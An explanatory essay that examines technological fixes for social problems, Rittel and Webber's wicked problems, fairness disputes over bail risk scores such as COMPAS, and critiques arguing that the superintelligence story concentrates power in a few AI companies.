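Ito draws on Meadows's essay on leverage points, the places in a system where a change can shift the whole. Meadows held that changing a system's numbers, or even its rules, does less than changing its goals or its paradigm, the shared beliefs behind the goals. With homelessness, a bigger shelter budget changes a number and new zoning changes a rule. A city changes its goal if it switches from reducing the number of people living outdoors to keeping people settled near their families. The paradigm changes if voters come to think of housing as a right instead of an investment.

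Ito expects such changes to spread through culture, as songs do, and puts more hope in this than in solving or optimizing. But it is hard to change a paradigm on purpose, and the results are harder to foresee than those of changing a budget. The history Ito recounts is discouraging, since he recalls that the hippie movement tried to build a "whole earth" culture in the 1960s and 1970s and that the world then swung back toward consumption. He still thinks people should keep working at every level of the system.

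Ito would judge success by flourishing, which he calls a measure of "vigor and health rather than scale or power". He suggests measuring how creatively a system adapts, how resilient it is, and whether it uses resources "in an interesting way". He cites Ise Shrine in Japan, which its priests have rebuilt every twenty years for 1,300 years, so an institution can evidently last without growing. But he gives no units for these qualities and no way to weigh one against another. They also describe the system rather than the people in it, who may do badly while the system does well. A drug cartel, for example, can adapt creatively, survive the arrest of its leaders and find unusual ways to smuggle drugs, such as by submarine.

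Ito could say that he left out a single measure on purpose, because one score for everything would be another master currency, and that he wants "a diverse array of measures" instead. That position is consistent, but a council that can afford only one of two projects still has to choose when the measures disagree. If the participants choose by arguing and voting, participant design looks a lot like democratic politics, and Ito says little about how they should settle their disagreements.

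### From the manifesto to *Against Reduction*

Ito planned the manifesto as an experiment in open publishing, with a public draft, then a revised version alongside essays by other people, and finally a printed book. The draft was online by the end of October 2017, and in December Boing Boing reported a "1.0" version still open to comments. MIT Media Lab's *JoDS Issue 3* announced the first responses, by writers including Stewart Brand and Nicholas Negroponte, in the *Journal of Design and Science*. An essay competition had ten winners, according to Velcro City's *The aesthetics of decentralisation*.

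Booksellers then listed *Resisting Reduction* (2020), a volume edited by Ito that contained the manifesto and nine responses. But in September 2019 Reif, then MIT's president, announced that Ito had resigned. Physics World's *MIT Media Lab boss quits over Jeffrey Epstein links* attributes the resignation to a report in *The New Yorker* that Ito and a colleague had worked to keep donations from Epstein, a financier and sex trafficker, anonymous.

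In 2021 MIT Press published a different book, *Against Reduction*, by Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues. It contains seven essays, an introduction by Kate Darling, who studies robot ethics, and the manifesto as an appendix. The dates suggest that the scandal explains the change, but this is only an inference, since the publisher credits the manifesto as the book's inspiration and doesn't mention the earlier volume in its description. The description is also milder than Ito's title. The publisher writes that "we need not always resist reduction", because simplifying helps people interpret complicated situations.

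Several contributors think Ito didn't go far enough. In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to object that he still puts human beings at the center. They call extended intelligence "doggedly narrow" and propose a "circle of relationships" that could include animals, land and AI. They write that Hawaiians already judge conduct by flourishing and consider the health of the land and the people together. Even a reader who doesn't believe that stones have spirits can see that measuring only human welfare may leave out the mines that supply metal for computers.

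When Archer Pechawis, the essay's Plains Cree author, raised the idea of AI as kin at a dinner party, most of the guests, who were mainly Native, opposed it. One wrote afterward that AI was already an exploitative technology. Pechawis worries less about rogue machines than about anonymous ones working for governments and corporations, which could repeat their makers' mistakes with greater consequences and less accountability. That danger would be greater if societies turned out to be computable.

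In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Costanza-Chock shares Ito's worry about profit but argues that race and gender also matter, because they interlock with class. Costanza-Chock, who is transgender and nonbinary, describes going through an airport body scanner. An officer selects "male" or "female", and the software compares the traveler's body with a statistical norm for that sex and highlights any difference. Whichever the officer selects, the scanner marks Costanza-Chock as a risk. A faster computer would make the same mistake if the officer still had only those two options.

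Part of Costanza-Chock's remedy is finer measurement. Most audits for bias in software look at one characteristic at a time. Suppose a benefits program wrongly rejects 12 percent of Black women and 12 percent of white men, but no Black men or white women, and the four groups are the same size. Auditing by race would show a 6 percent error rate for both races, and auditing by sex would show the same for both sexes. Only auditing the four groups separately would reveal the problem. This finer audit is still a reduction, but a better one. Costanza-Chock also wants designers to draw on the experience of the people whom such systems harm, who often know about errors that nobody else has noticed. For example, most transgender travelers know how the scanners sort bodies, which most other travelers don't.

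Zhang's essay gives a reason to doubt that a system without a central controller will serve everyone. Blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records without a central authority, was supposed to take power away from banks, but in a passage that Velcro City quotes, Zhang says bankers and venture capitalists have reaped much of the reward. Online platforms likewise spread the work among millions of people while the wealth stays with a few corporations. Zhang writes, "Political economy cannot be replaced by technology alone", and argues that decentralized services would serve the public only under some form of governance, perhaps nationalization.

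## The case that social problems have no definite solutions

More than fifty years before Zhang wrote that technology can't replace political economy, Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked how much of politics technology could bypass. He coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). He later recalled that he meant inventions that "could help resolve predominantly social problems" (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018).

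### The technological fix

*Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) attributes social problems to many people behaving in socially unacceptable ways, so solving one means persuading each of them to act differently, often against their short-term interest. A technical problem requires far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, for example, organizing the project was comparatively simple. Weinberg therefore asks whether engineers could turn social problems into technical ones without changing people's attitudes.

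A safer car protects even careless and drunk drivers, without a campaign having to persuade millions of people to drive carefully. A woman needs to agree to an intrauterine device (IUD) only once, instead of remembering a contraceptive pill every day. Southern California could persuade people to use less water, take water from somebody weaker, or extract it from the sea with cheap nuclear power. Weinberg even thought that the hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than religious leaders had, because it left no rational alternative to peace.

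He called such fixes "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them enough, and he admitted that they tend to replace one social problem with another. He also agreed that technology "will never replace social engineering", but he thought it could give reformers more options and more time.

Weinberg's own examples had mixed results. India's IUD campaign faltered within a few years, partly because many women suffered bleeding and pain and clinics gave them little follow-up care. Officials then relied more on sterilization, which led to the coercion of the 1970s. Desalination worked better. Israel now gets most of its drinking water from the sea, though without using nuclear power. Weinberg had hoped that an Israeli plant would ease the dispute over the Jordan River. Israel has since sold extra water to the kingdom of Jordan, but the dispute over who should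 govern the land remains unresolved.

Weinberg's most notorious proposal concerned the riots of August 1965 in Watts, a Black district of Los Angeles. Technology and Society recounts that he noticed riots usually happened in hot weather, and wrote to President Johnson's science adviser to suggest giving air conditioners to people in the slums. In the 1966 essay he listed the idea among "really fanciful" fixes. If heat does make violence more likely, air conditioners might have saved some lives, and a cool home is worth having anyway. But police brutality had set off the riots, so whether a summer without riots counts as a success depends on whether one thinks the problem is rioting or policing.

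Weinberg wanted the government to assign teams of engineers to social problems. He had mixed feelings about public participation, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. The people of Watts might have described the problem differently from a team at Oak Ridge.

### Street crime as a wicked problem

Horst Rittel taught design and Melvin Webber taught city planning at the University of California, Berkeley. Their paper *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) contrasts "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, with "wicked" ones, which in their view include nearly all public policy problems. By "wicked" they mean tricky or vicious, as in a vicious circle, rather than evil. They list ten properties of wicked problems, four of which matter most when a computer is supposed to solve one. Street crime, an example they often use, illustrates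 all four.

A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because nobody can state it fully without already having a solution in mind. Suppose an analyst has to collect the facts about street crime for a city. If the cause is too few police, she needs patrol records. If it is unemployment, she needs figures on jobs, and if it is guns, she needs sales records. Each explanation determines both what she should collect and what the city should do. To gather everything relevant in advance, she would need a list of all possible remedies, and no such list exists. The possible remedies Rittel and Webber suggest include disarming the police, repealing the laws that make some acts criminal, giving would-be thieves free loot and shooting all criminals.

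A much more intelligent analyst could consider hundreds of possible causes of crime at once and estimate how much each contributes. That would help, since some popular explanations of crime are false. But a city can also reduce crime by legalizing marijuana, and even this analyst couldn't tell from any amount of crime data whether that solves the problem or only changes what counts as a crime.

Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. A chess player knows when the game is over, but a city can always reduce street crime a little further, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. An engineer can always make a bridge a little stronger too, so this property is less distinctive than Rittel and Webber suggest. But the engineer usually has a standard to meet, such as the load the bridge must carry. There is no agreed standard for how many robberies a city should accept, particularly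 if preventing one more means searching another hundred innocent people.

Solutions to wicked problems are good or bad, not true or false. Rittel and Webber imagine a city that hires more police. Arrests rise, but so do offenses, though slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Opponents can point to the rise in offenses, while supporters can point to the arrests, say that crime would otherwise have risen more, or blame an unusual influx of criminals. Rittel and Webber conclude that no test could settle the dispute.

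They overstate their case here. In Minneapolis in the late 1980s, the criminologists Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd identified 110 small high-crime areas and had police send extra patrols to a random half of them. The patrols modestly reduced calls about crime. An experiment like this can refute the claim that patrols make no difference, but it can't show whether the reduction justified putting more police on the streets of residents who dislike having them there. People who accept the same figures can disagree about that.

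Finally, planners can't try out solutions without consequences. A chess player who loses can start again, but a city can't build a freeway just to see how it works. If police wrongly arrest a man during an experimental crackdown, he may lose his job, and ending the experiment won't restore it. Scientists don't blame one another for proposing hypotheses that later fail, whereas Rittel and Webber hold that a planner "has no right to be wrong". Small pilot programs reduce the harm from mistakes, and simulations could reduce it further if the simulated residents behaved enough like real ones.

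All four properties come in degrees, and problems can become tamer. Rittel and Webber praise earlier professionals for paving the streets, piping in clean water and nearly eliminating dread diseases. They call these problems "relatively easy" and think people broadly agreed about them. But Victorian taxpayers fought for years over who should pay for sewers. Sanitation looks tame today partly because engineers learned to provide it and the public came to expect it.

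Some kinds of street crime have become tamer in the same way. Electronic immobilizers, which the European Union required in new cars from 1998, stop a thief from starting a car without its key. They prevented many thefts without anyone having to settle why people steal. So technology can sometimes reduce a problem that has been called wicked. Rittel and Webber are more convincing when they say that groups with different values will judge the same outcome differently. They expected such disagreements to grow as societies became more diverse, and more technical skill does not remove them.

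### Deciding and choosing

Rittel and Webber considered leaving these disagreements to wise experts. They thought this might make the reasoning clearer but would not necessarily improve the outcomes, since experts also have their own views of what is good. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a similar worry about machines in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning users' statements into questions. He was alarmed when people confided in it and some psychiatrists took it for the beginning of automated therapy.

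Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. In his sense, deciding is calculation by rules that a programmer can write down, while choosing takes judgment, which draws on a person's values and experience. For example, a city council has to choose how many wrongful searches it would accept to prevent one robbery, and a program can then decide where to send the patrols.

Weizenbaum's main claim in drawing this distinction was moral. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He allowed that a computer might reach correct verdicts, but held that people ought not to give it the job, because it would reach them on grounds that no human being should accept. The distinction could also be read as a prediction that computers would never exercise judgment. That prediction now looks wrong,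 since current AI models weigh vague considerations and write reasoned opinions about them.

Defendants might disagree with Weizenbaum's principle. If human judges jail the wrong people more often than a program would, following the principle means more people are wrongly jailed. A community might therefore choose to let a machine make certain decisions, much as people sometimes agree to settle a dispute by drawing lots. Even then, somebody has to make that choice and answer for it, so this part of Weizenbaum's argument doesn't depend on how good the machines are.

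### Solutions that select their problems

The writer Evgeny Morozov popularized "solutionism" as a pejorative in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). In an excerpt that Policy Options published, he describes solutionism as an ideology that justifies recasting complex social situations as problems with "definite, computable solutions".

Morozov argues that technology is the wrong tool for wicked problems, and that solutionists presume a problem instead of investigating it. He also says that some of what they want to eliminate, such as inefficiency and ambiguity, does good. An ambiguous sentence in a treaty, for example, may let two governments sign when neither could have accepted a clear one.

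Morozov argues that people define problems to fit the available solutions. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, he told his interviewer, Schüll, that sensors and smartphones had made new kinds of solutions possible, and people then began to see problems for them to solve. His main example in the excerpt is education. Online courses can deliver facts to hundreds of thousands of students, so their promoters describe education as the delivery of facts. Learning to think critically takes contact with teachers, which costs more, and Morozov fears that administrators will prefer whatever produces the most graduates per dollar.

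Weinberg had noticed the same effect and found it useful. He doubted that people would have worried nearly as much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not offered a neat solution. This effect can help by drawing attention to a neglected problem, but problems without neat solutions may get less attention than they deserve.

In April 2020 the Dutch government announced a smartphone app to support the municipal health workers who traced the contacts of people with COVID-19 and had more cases than they could handle. Siffels and Sharon (2024), in *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, tracked the official descriptions of the app's purpose until December. The government kept the app as its solution but changed the problem it was meant to solve. By the time the app was released in the fall, officials had stopped presenting it as relief for overworked tracers and instead said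 that tracing by hand was too slow and missed too many contacts. They also loosened the test of success. At first the government wanted 60 percent of people to use the app, but later officials said they would have to start using it and see how effective it was.

Officials may change their minds for good reasons, and it was sensible to want faster warnings in a pandemic. Siffels and Sharon accept that people always construct problems to some extent, but they object that the Dutch government changed the problem without carefully comparing alternatives to the app. They call the tracers' workload an "orphan problem" because it had prompted the search for a solution, but the solution no longer addressed it.

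Morozov can be careless about the people he criticizes. Schüll, an anthropologist, had spent time with the Quantified Self movement, whose members record data about their own lives, and found them more playful and self-critical than he had claimed. He admitted relying on their manifestos. He also told her that he locks his phone and internet cable in a safe with a timer so that he can write, and conceded that a critic could call this a private fix that leaves the larger system unchanged. But Morozov defined the problem and chose the device himself, and he had to live with the results. When a city installs cameras in somebody else's neighborhood, the people making those choices don't have to live with the results.

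### Fixes that change habits and fixes that don't

*Technological Remedies for Social Problems* (Sætra and Selinger, 2024) redefines "techno-fix" and "solutionism" as neutral terms, because both had become insults. It defines a techno-fix as a way of addressing a social problem with technology, with little use of political power or economic incentives to change people's behavior and no need for new social norms. Electric cars are one of its examples, since people can go on driving much as before. Techno-solutionism uses technology to build a different and supposedly better society, and typically changes norms a great deal. The paper's examples include large-scale climate engineering and replacing human institutions with computational systems that manage a country's economy.

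Car safety shows the difference between a techno-fix and social engineering. An airbag is a techno-fix because it protects people without their having to do anything. A seat belt works only if people wear it, and in the early 1980s only about one American in seven did. About nine in ten do now, after decades of laws, fines and advertising. Seat belts have saved many thousands of lives, but getting people to wear them took a good deal of the social engineering that Weinberg hoped to avoid.

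By these definitions, an AI system that discovers a cure for a disease provides something close to a techno-fix, while using AI to run a city's police, housing and transport is techno-solutionism. Neither label shows whether a project is wise, and Sætra and Selinger want critics to give reasons beyond the label. They also point out that people who propose to transform society can hardly deny that they are engaged in politics.

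A techno-fix can be political too, because leaving things as they are benefits some people more than others. Air conditioners, for example, would have left the Los Angeles police as they were. Johnston (2020) observes in *The Future for Fixing* that promoters of such fixes tend to name the people who will benefit and neglect the possible harms. He notes that the sensors of a "smart city" could ease congestion for drivers or help the government find and contain protesters.

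### Technology as an amplifier

The difference between those two uses of the same sensors illustrates a thesis of Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India. In *Geek Heresy* (2015), he argued that technology amplifies the intentions and capacities that people and institutions already have. Suppose computers double the amount by which a school raises its pupils' test scores each year. A good school goes from 10 points a year to 20, and a bad one from 2 to 4. Both improve, but the gap between their yearly gains grows from 8 points to 16. Technology also amplifies any bad intentions the people in charge have.

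The computer scientist Moshe Vardi reviews some of the evidence in a column in Communications of the ACM. The United States poverty rate stayed roughly level through fifty years of progress in computing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the official rate counts cash income before tax and leaves out food aid and tax credits. The failures of particular projects are stronger evidence. One Laptop per Child, launched in 2005 to transform education in poor countries, ran into political and logistical trouble within a few years. Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of online courses, concluded by 2014 that the basic version of these courses was great for the top 5 percent of students but not for the other 95 percent.

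Vardi sympathizes with Toyama but thinks the polio vaccine refutes the strong form of the thesis, which is that technology does good only where social trends or institutions are already favorable. The vaccine cut polio, which had once terrified parents, to about 100 known cases worldwide in 2015. Toyama could say that governments willing to vaccinate children were themselves a favorable institution. Vardi replies that the thesis is a tautology if every success counts as proof that conditions were favorable.

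A researcher could avoid the tautology by rating schools before the laptops arrive and checking whether the higher-rated schools gain more. The thesis probably holds best for technologies that need skilled use every day. A laptop needs a teacher who can use it well, while a vaccinated child stays protected even if the clinic closes. Weinberg liked the IUD for the same reason. An AI tutor that worked well without a good teacher would be more like the vaccine, and would weaken Toyama's case considerably.

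### Five traps and a bail score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, demand bail or keep the defendant in jail. Many courts give the judge a computer-generated score that estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. Programmers have worked hard to make these scores fair. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness belongs to the whole court and not to the score. Programmers are trained in abstraction, which means treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. Selbst and colleagues describe five traps this can lead to:

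- Framing: modeling too little of the system, for instance the score but not the judge who reads it.
- Portability: reusing a tool in a setting for which nobody designed it.
- Formalism: treating a mathematical formula as the full meaning of an idea such as fairness.
- Ripple effect: overlooking how a tool changes the behavior and values of the people around it.
- Solutionism: never asking whether the best answer involves technology at all.

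The formalism trap is the clearest case of a dispute over how to specify a problem. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a widely used risk score, was unfair because its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, answered that the score was fair because it was equally accurate for both groups.

Both sides can be right. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants. If released, 500 people in group A would miss their hearing, and 200 in group B. In each group, a score correctly flags 80 percent of the people who would miss it:

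| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss the hearing | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would attend | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of attenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, as Northpointe's standard requires. But among people who would have come to court, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B, which is the kind of inequality ProPublica objected to. When the groups' underlying rates differ, no score that makes mistakes can be equally reliable for both groups and also have equal error rates. A more intelligent program could make fewer mistakes, and the conflict would disappear if it made none. But even a perfect score wouldn't determine whether missing a hearing is a good enough reason to jail somebody who hasn't been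 convicted.

Selbst and colleagues add that fairness often depends on reasons and procedures as well as results. An employer may fire a worker for being late but not for her race, although she loses her job either way. A formula that compares only outcomes can't distinguish the two cases. A defendant might also want to dispute the score in front of the judge, which a court can allow only by changing its procedure.

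"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" suggests checking for its traps in reverse order, so a court would first consider whether it needs a risk score at all. If its aim is to have fewer people in jail awaiting trial, it could simply release most people charged with nonviolent crimes. If defendants miss hearings because they are poor and can't take time off work, evening sessions might help more than a score. If the court still wants a score, it should next consider how people will react. Defendants may lie on a questionnaire like the one for the risk assessment tool COMPAS, which asked how many of their friends had been arrested. After an election, a new government might use a tool meant for releasing people to detain more of them.

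Judges can also undo a fairness guarantee, because the guarantee covers only the score's recommendations and not the court's decisions. A score might treat two groups equally in one respect by recommending jail for 200 of the 1,000 defendants in each. If judges then release 80 of those 200 in one group and only 20 in the other, the court jails 120 people from the first group and 180 from the second.

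When a system is too complex to model, Selbst and colleagues recommend strongly resisting the introduction of new technology. But rejecting a score can also harm defendants, because judges who work without one may be biased, which is why reformers wanted scores in the first place. Selbst and colleagues accept that a court should compare a proposed score with its existing practice and with other policies. A flawed score could be better than those alternatives in one county and worse in another.

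To make the comparison, the court has to decide what counts as better. Rittel and Webber made the same point about optimization, in which a computer searches for the best plan. Someone first has to specify the permitted actions, the constraints and a measure of performance, and they called this step "the wicked part of the problem". For bail, people disagree about whether releasing nearly everyone is a permitted action, whether equal error rates are a constraint, and how many days in jail for innocent people would outweigh one prevented robbery. Where people agree on these things, as they largely did with kidney exchange, a computer can help a great deal.

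A very capable AI could help people who disagree by showing them what each policy would probably do, and it might find one that nearly everyone prefers. It could also ask every resident what they prefer and calculate a compromise, but it would need a rule for counting the answers. For instance, the rule might give extra weight to victims of robbery or to people who have been in jail. The residents would disagree about the rule as well.

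## The case that the Singularity story serves those who tell it

Whoever builds the AI that asks residents what they prefer is well placed to choose how to count their answers. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, treats this kind of power as the central issue in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). He argues that predictions of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every kind of thinking, are mainly "a strategy for power".

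The story he objects to is roughly that superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody can stop it, and that it could save humanity or destroy it. On this account, everyone therefore depends on the few companies that can build it responsibly, and those companies need a great deal of money and freedom. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who have both warned of disaster, run companies that are building the technology. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) likewise complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate.

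Critics say that the Singularity story draws attention away from harm that AI already does, makes concentrated power look necessary, and repeats religious hopes of salvation. None of this would show that the story is false. A company that sells flood insurance profits from forecasts of heavy rain, but the forecasts may still be right.

### Attention to present harms

O'Sullivan starts with people who already work under AI. Amazon uses handheld devices to choose warehouse workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and fire those who fall behind. Content moderators, mostly in poor countries, watch child abuse and other violence so that AI systems can learn to filter it out. Legislators could address much of this with ordinary laws, but O'Sullivan thinks the prospect of superintelligence makes them seem pointless: "Why reorganize the workplace when work itself might soon be obsolete?"

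He finds the same bias in policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labor and civil rights but placed its firmest duties on developers of very large models, and Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company's safety policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

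These examples show that officials and companies pay attention to extreme risks, but not that present harms would otherwise have received more attention. When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed both its safety tests and its civil rights provisions, so opponents of regulation didn't target only one kind. The British case is better evidence that concern about extreme risks displaces concern about present harms. When the government renamed the taskforce's successor the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it excluded bias from the institute's work. But it gave priority to weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and images of child abuse. Several of these are present harms, and none of them requires a superintelligence.

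In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into premises. For each premise, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes anything away from present problems. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that warnings of extinction caused this. More probably, ChatGPT both attracted the investors and alarmed people. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, but readers can check this reasoning without trusting him.

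The best experimental evidence also counts against the charge of distraction, at least for individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which participants in every group thought more likely than extinction.

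One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third experiment, which had more participants, found no such drop.

A survey respondent can rate every risk as high, though, while a legislature has limited time. Suppose a labor ministry has 40 inspectors who investigate software that manages workers, and it moves 15 of them to a new team on superintelligence. That would displace attention in O'Sullivan's sense, but hiring 15 new people for the team would not. To test whether displacement happens, researchers would need staffing records from several governments, before and after each took up extreme risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language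 Models* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the effects on funding, expertise and regulation among the open questions.

Surveys that make experts choose among risks are closer to the legislature's position. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts to pick their three greatest concerns from 24 kinds of AI risk. If the choices had been spread evenly, 12.5 percent of the experts would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8 percent, and the centralization of power came second, with 23.5 percent. Evidently, fear of a rogue machine hasn't stopped experts from worrying about O'Sullivan's subject. However, the question covered only harm before 2030, which favors risks that are already visible.

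O'Sullivan blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, for putting money and staff behind the fear of superintelligence. Some effective altruists count future people equally with living ones. If 10,000 trillion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million lives on average, as many as malaria kills in about sixteen years. By this calculation, hardly any present harm is as important as the risk of extinction, although nobody can measure a change of one in a billion.

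But many who now warn of extinction don't need such calculations. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. With today's population, a 10 percent chance amounts to over 800 million expected deaths, and the warehouse workers are among those at risk. Hubinger may be badly wrong, but to show that, a critic has to dispute his estimate rather than assume the danger is distant.

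### Why a few companies should be in charge

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) traces the concentration of power to the leading laboratories' goal of building machines that match and then surpass human intelligence without people's help. If the laboratories judge a system by what it achieves alone, they will put as many resources as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible. A small group of engineers then directs an enormous amount of capital.

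Siddarth and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early language model. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in a single year through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees, so the investment came to nearly $7 million per employee. They estimate that the Soviet planning agency directed roughly as much investment per employee in 1975. They would rather fund tools that help people work together, like Wikipedia and Taiwan's online consultations, and they call this "an ecology rather than an eschatology" (eschatology is the study of the end of the world). One of them, the economist Glen Weyl, says in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective achievement, which resembles Ito's view of companies.

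Siddarth and colleagues also called the pursuit of autonomous intelligence unproductive. That claim is much harder to defend now that the resulting systems have solved famous problems in mathematics. Their point about power still holds, and it is more pressing because the systems work. But a machine can be autonomous without its use being centrally controlled. Meta has released models that anybody can download and run. Most organizations can't afford to train the largest ones, but that is because chips and electricity are expensive, which would be true whatever engineers said about the Singularity.

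O'Sullivan's account of OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 raises a similar doubt. The board tried to dismiss Altman because it questioned his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the directors who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the interests of capital override talk of saving humanity when the two conflict. If so, capital could probably have prevailed without such talk. A few companies came to dominate internet search and social media without promising a Singularity.

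The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues well against a common, cruder version of the charge, that executives invented the danger to sell shares, distract the public or get their smaller rivals banned. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Dario Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Others have left the companies and given up valuable shares to warn the public.

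This refutes the claim that the fear began as marketing, but O'Sullivan's argument doesn't require the storytellers to be insincere. A king who believes that God chose him still benefits when his subjects believe it too. Ball suspects that the technology companies have come to believe their own myth of special genius, and that the myth impresses journalists and politicians who lack the means to question it.

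The story becomes useful to a company when combined with two premises, that nobody can stop the technology and that the company would be more careful than its rivals. An executive needs both to get from "self-improving AI could kill everyone" to "so we must build it first", because the danger alone would more naturally suggest that governments should forbid it. O'Sullivan attacks the premise that nobody can stop it, which he translates as "you can't stop us". He is right that this is partly a claim about politics, because chips, data centers and permits all depend on human decisions. Whether governments could agree to limit them is uncertain, but executives who say they can't are making a prediction that suits their own interests.

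### Suspecting the skeptics

The same suspicion applies to people who dismiss the danger. Companies with a risky and profitable product have more often played the risk down than up. Tobacco companies spent decades encouraging doubt that smoking causes lung cancer, and oil companies did the same with climate change. An AI company that wanted to avoid regulation could pay to spread doubt about superintelligence, and the doubt would be hard to dispel because there is no superintelligence to observe yet. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Academics have also had a reason to disown grand predictions, because governments cut AI funding in the 1970s after earlier promises failed.

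An AI company can also gain from sounding worried, much as an oil company gains from advertising its wind farms. So if commercial interest discredits a claim, it discredits both warnings and reassurances about AI, and we learn nothing about the technology. It is more informative to ask whether people held a view before they could profit from it, whether holding it means giving something up, and whether outsiders can check their reasons. Amodei does well on the first test, and the former employees who gave up their shares do well on the second. The third test matters most, and it applies to the argument rather than the person making it.

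### Salvation by machine

The charge that belief in the Singularity is a religion is older than the present companies. Ito made it, and the science journalist John Horgan writes in *The Singularity Cult* that believers too smart to worship God "worship tech" instead. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned writer, develops this charge in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to a technical one, suits an industry that depends on endless growth, and promises to lift people above all limits, including death. The first of these is the reductionism that Ito attacked. Becker's account suggests that it appeals to people because, if poverty and death are both engineering problems, engineers are the most important people alive.

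The Singularity story does resemble religion. Kurzweil hopes to live indefinitely, and believers in superintelligence have imagined at least four routes to immortality, from medical nanotechnology to reconstructing the dead from other people's memories. But a hope can resemble a religious one and still come true. People prayed for deliverance from smallpox for centuries before vaccination ended it. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot notes that warnings of doom resemble old myths, and infers that they matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That doesn't follow, because nuclear war also resembles Armageddon, and governments were right to negotiate over missiles.

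The four routes to immortality come from *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Ceglowski. Ceglowski defends judging a theory partly by its believers. He imagines people in robes coming to your door and saying that a UFO will arrive in two years. On what he calls the inside view, you should believe them if you can't refute their arguments after an hour. On the outside view, their robes, their remote compound and the way they speak in unison are reasons to dismiss them.

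Closing the door is reasonable because persuasive people can argue for almost anything, and groups of this kind have nearly always been wrong. The outside view works best when you can't test the claims yourself, when you have many similar cases to compare, and when the visitors want a lot from you. It works badly when you can get independent evidence. A doctor who recommends an operation may wear odd clothes and profit from it, but you can ask for the scan and a second opinion.

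In 2016, Ceglowski could fairly call the danger of superintelligence "completely inaccessible to experiment". He also argued that AI systems had nothing anyone could keep adjusting to improve them, short of retraining them on more data. Ten years later, researchers can test how much AI contributes to AI research, and the independent evaluator METR has done so at Anthropic. Events can also contradict Vinge's forecast, since he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came after 2030. The more of the argument people can test, the less its believers' resemblance to a cult should count against it.

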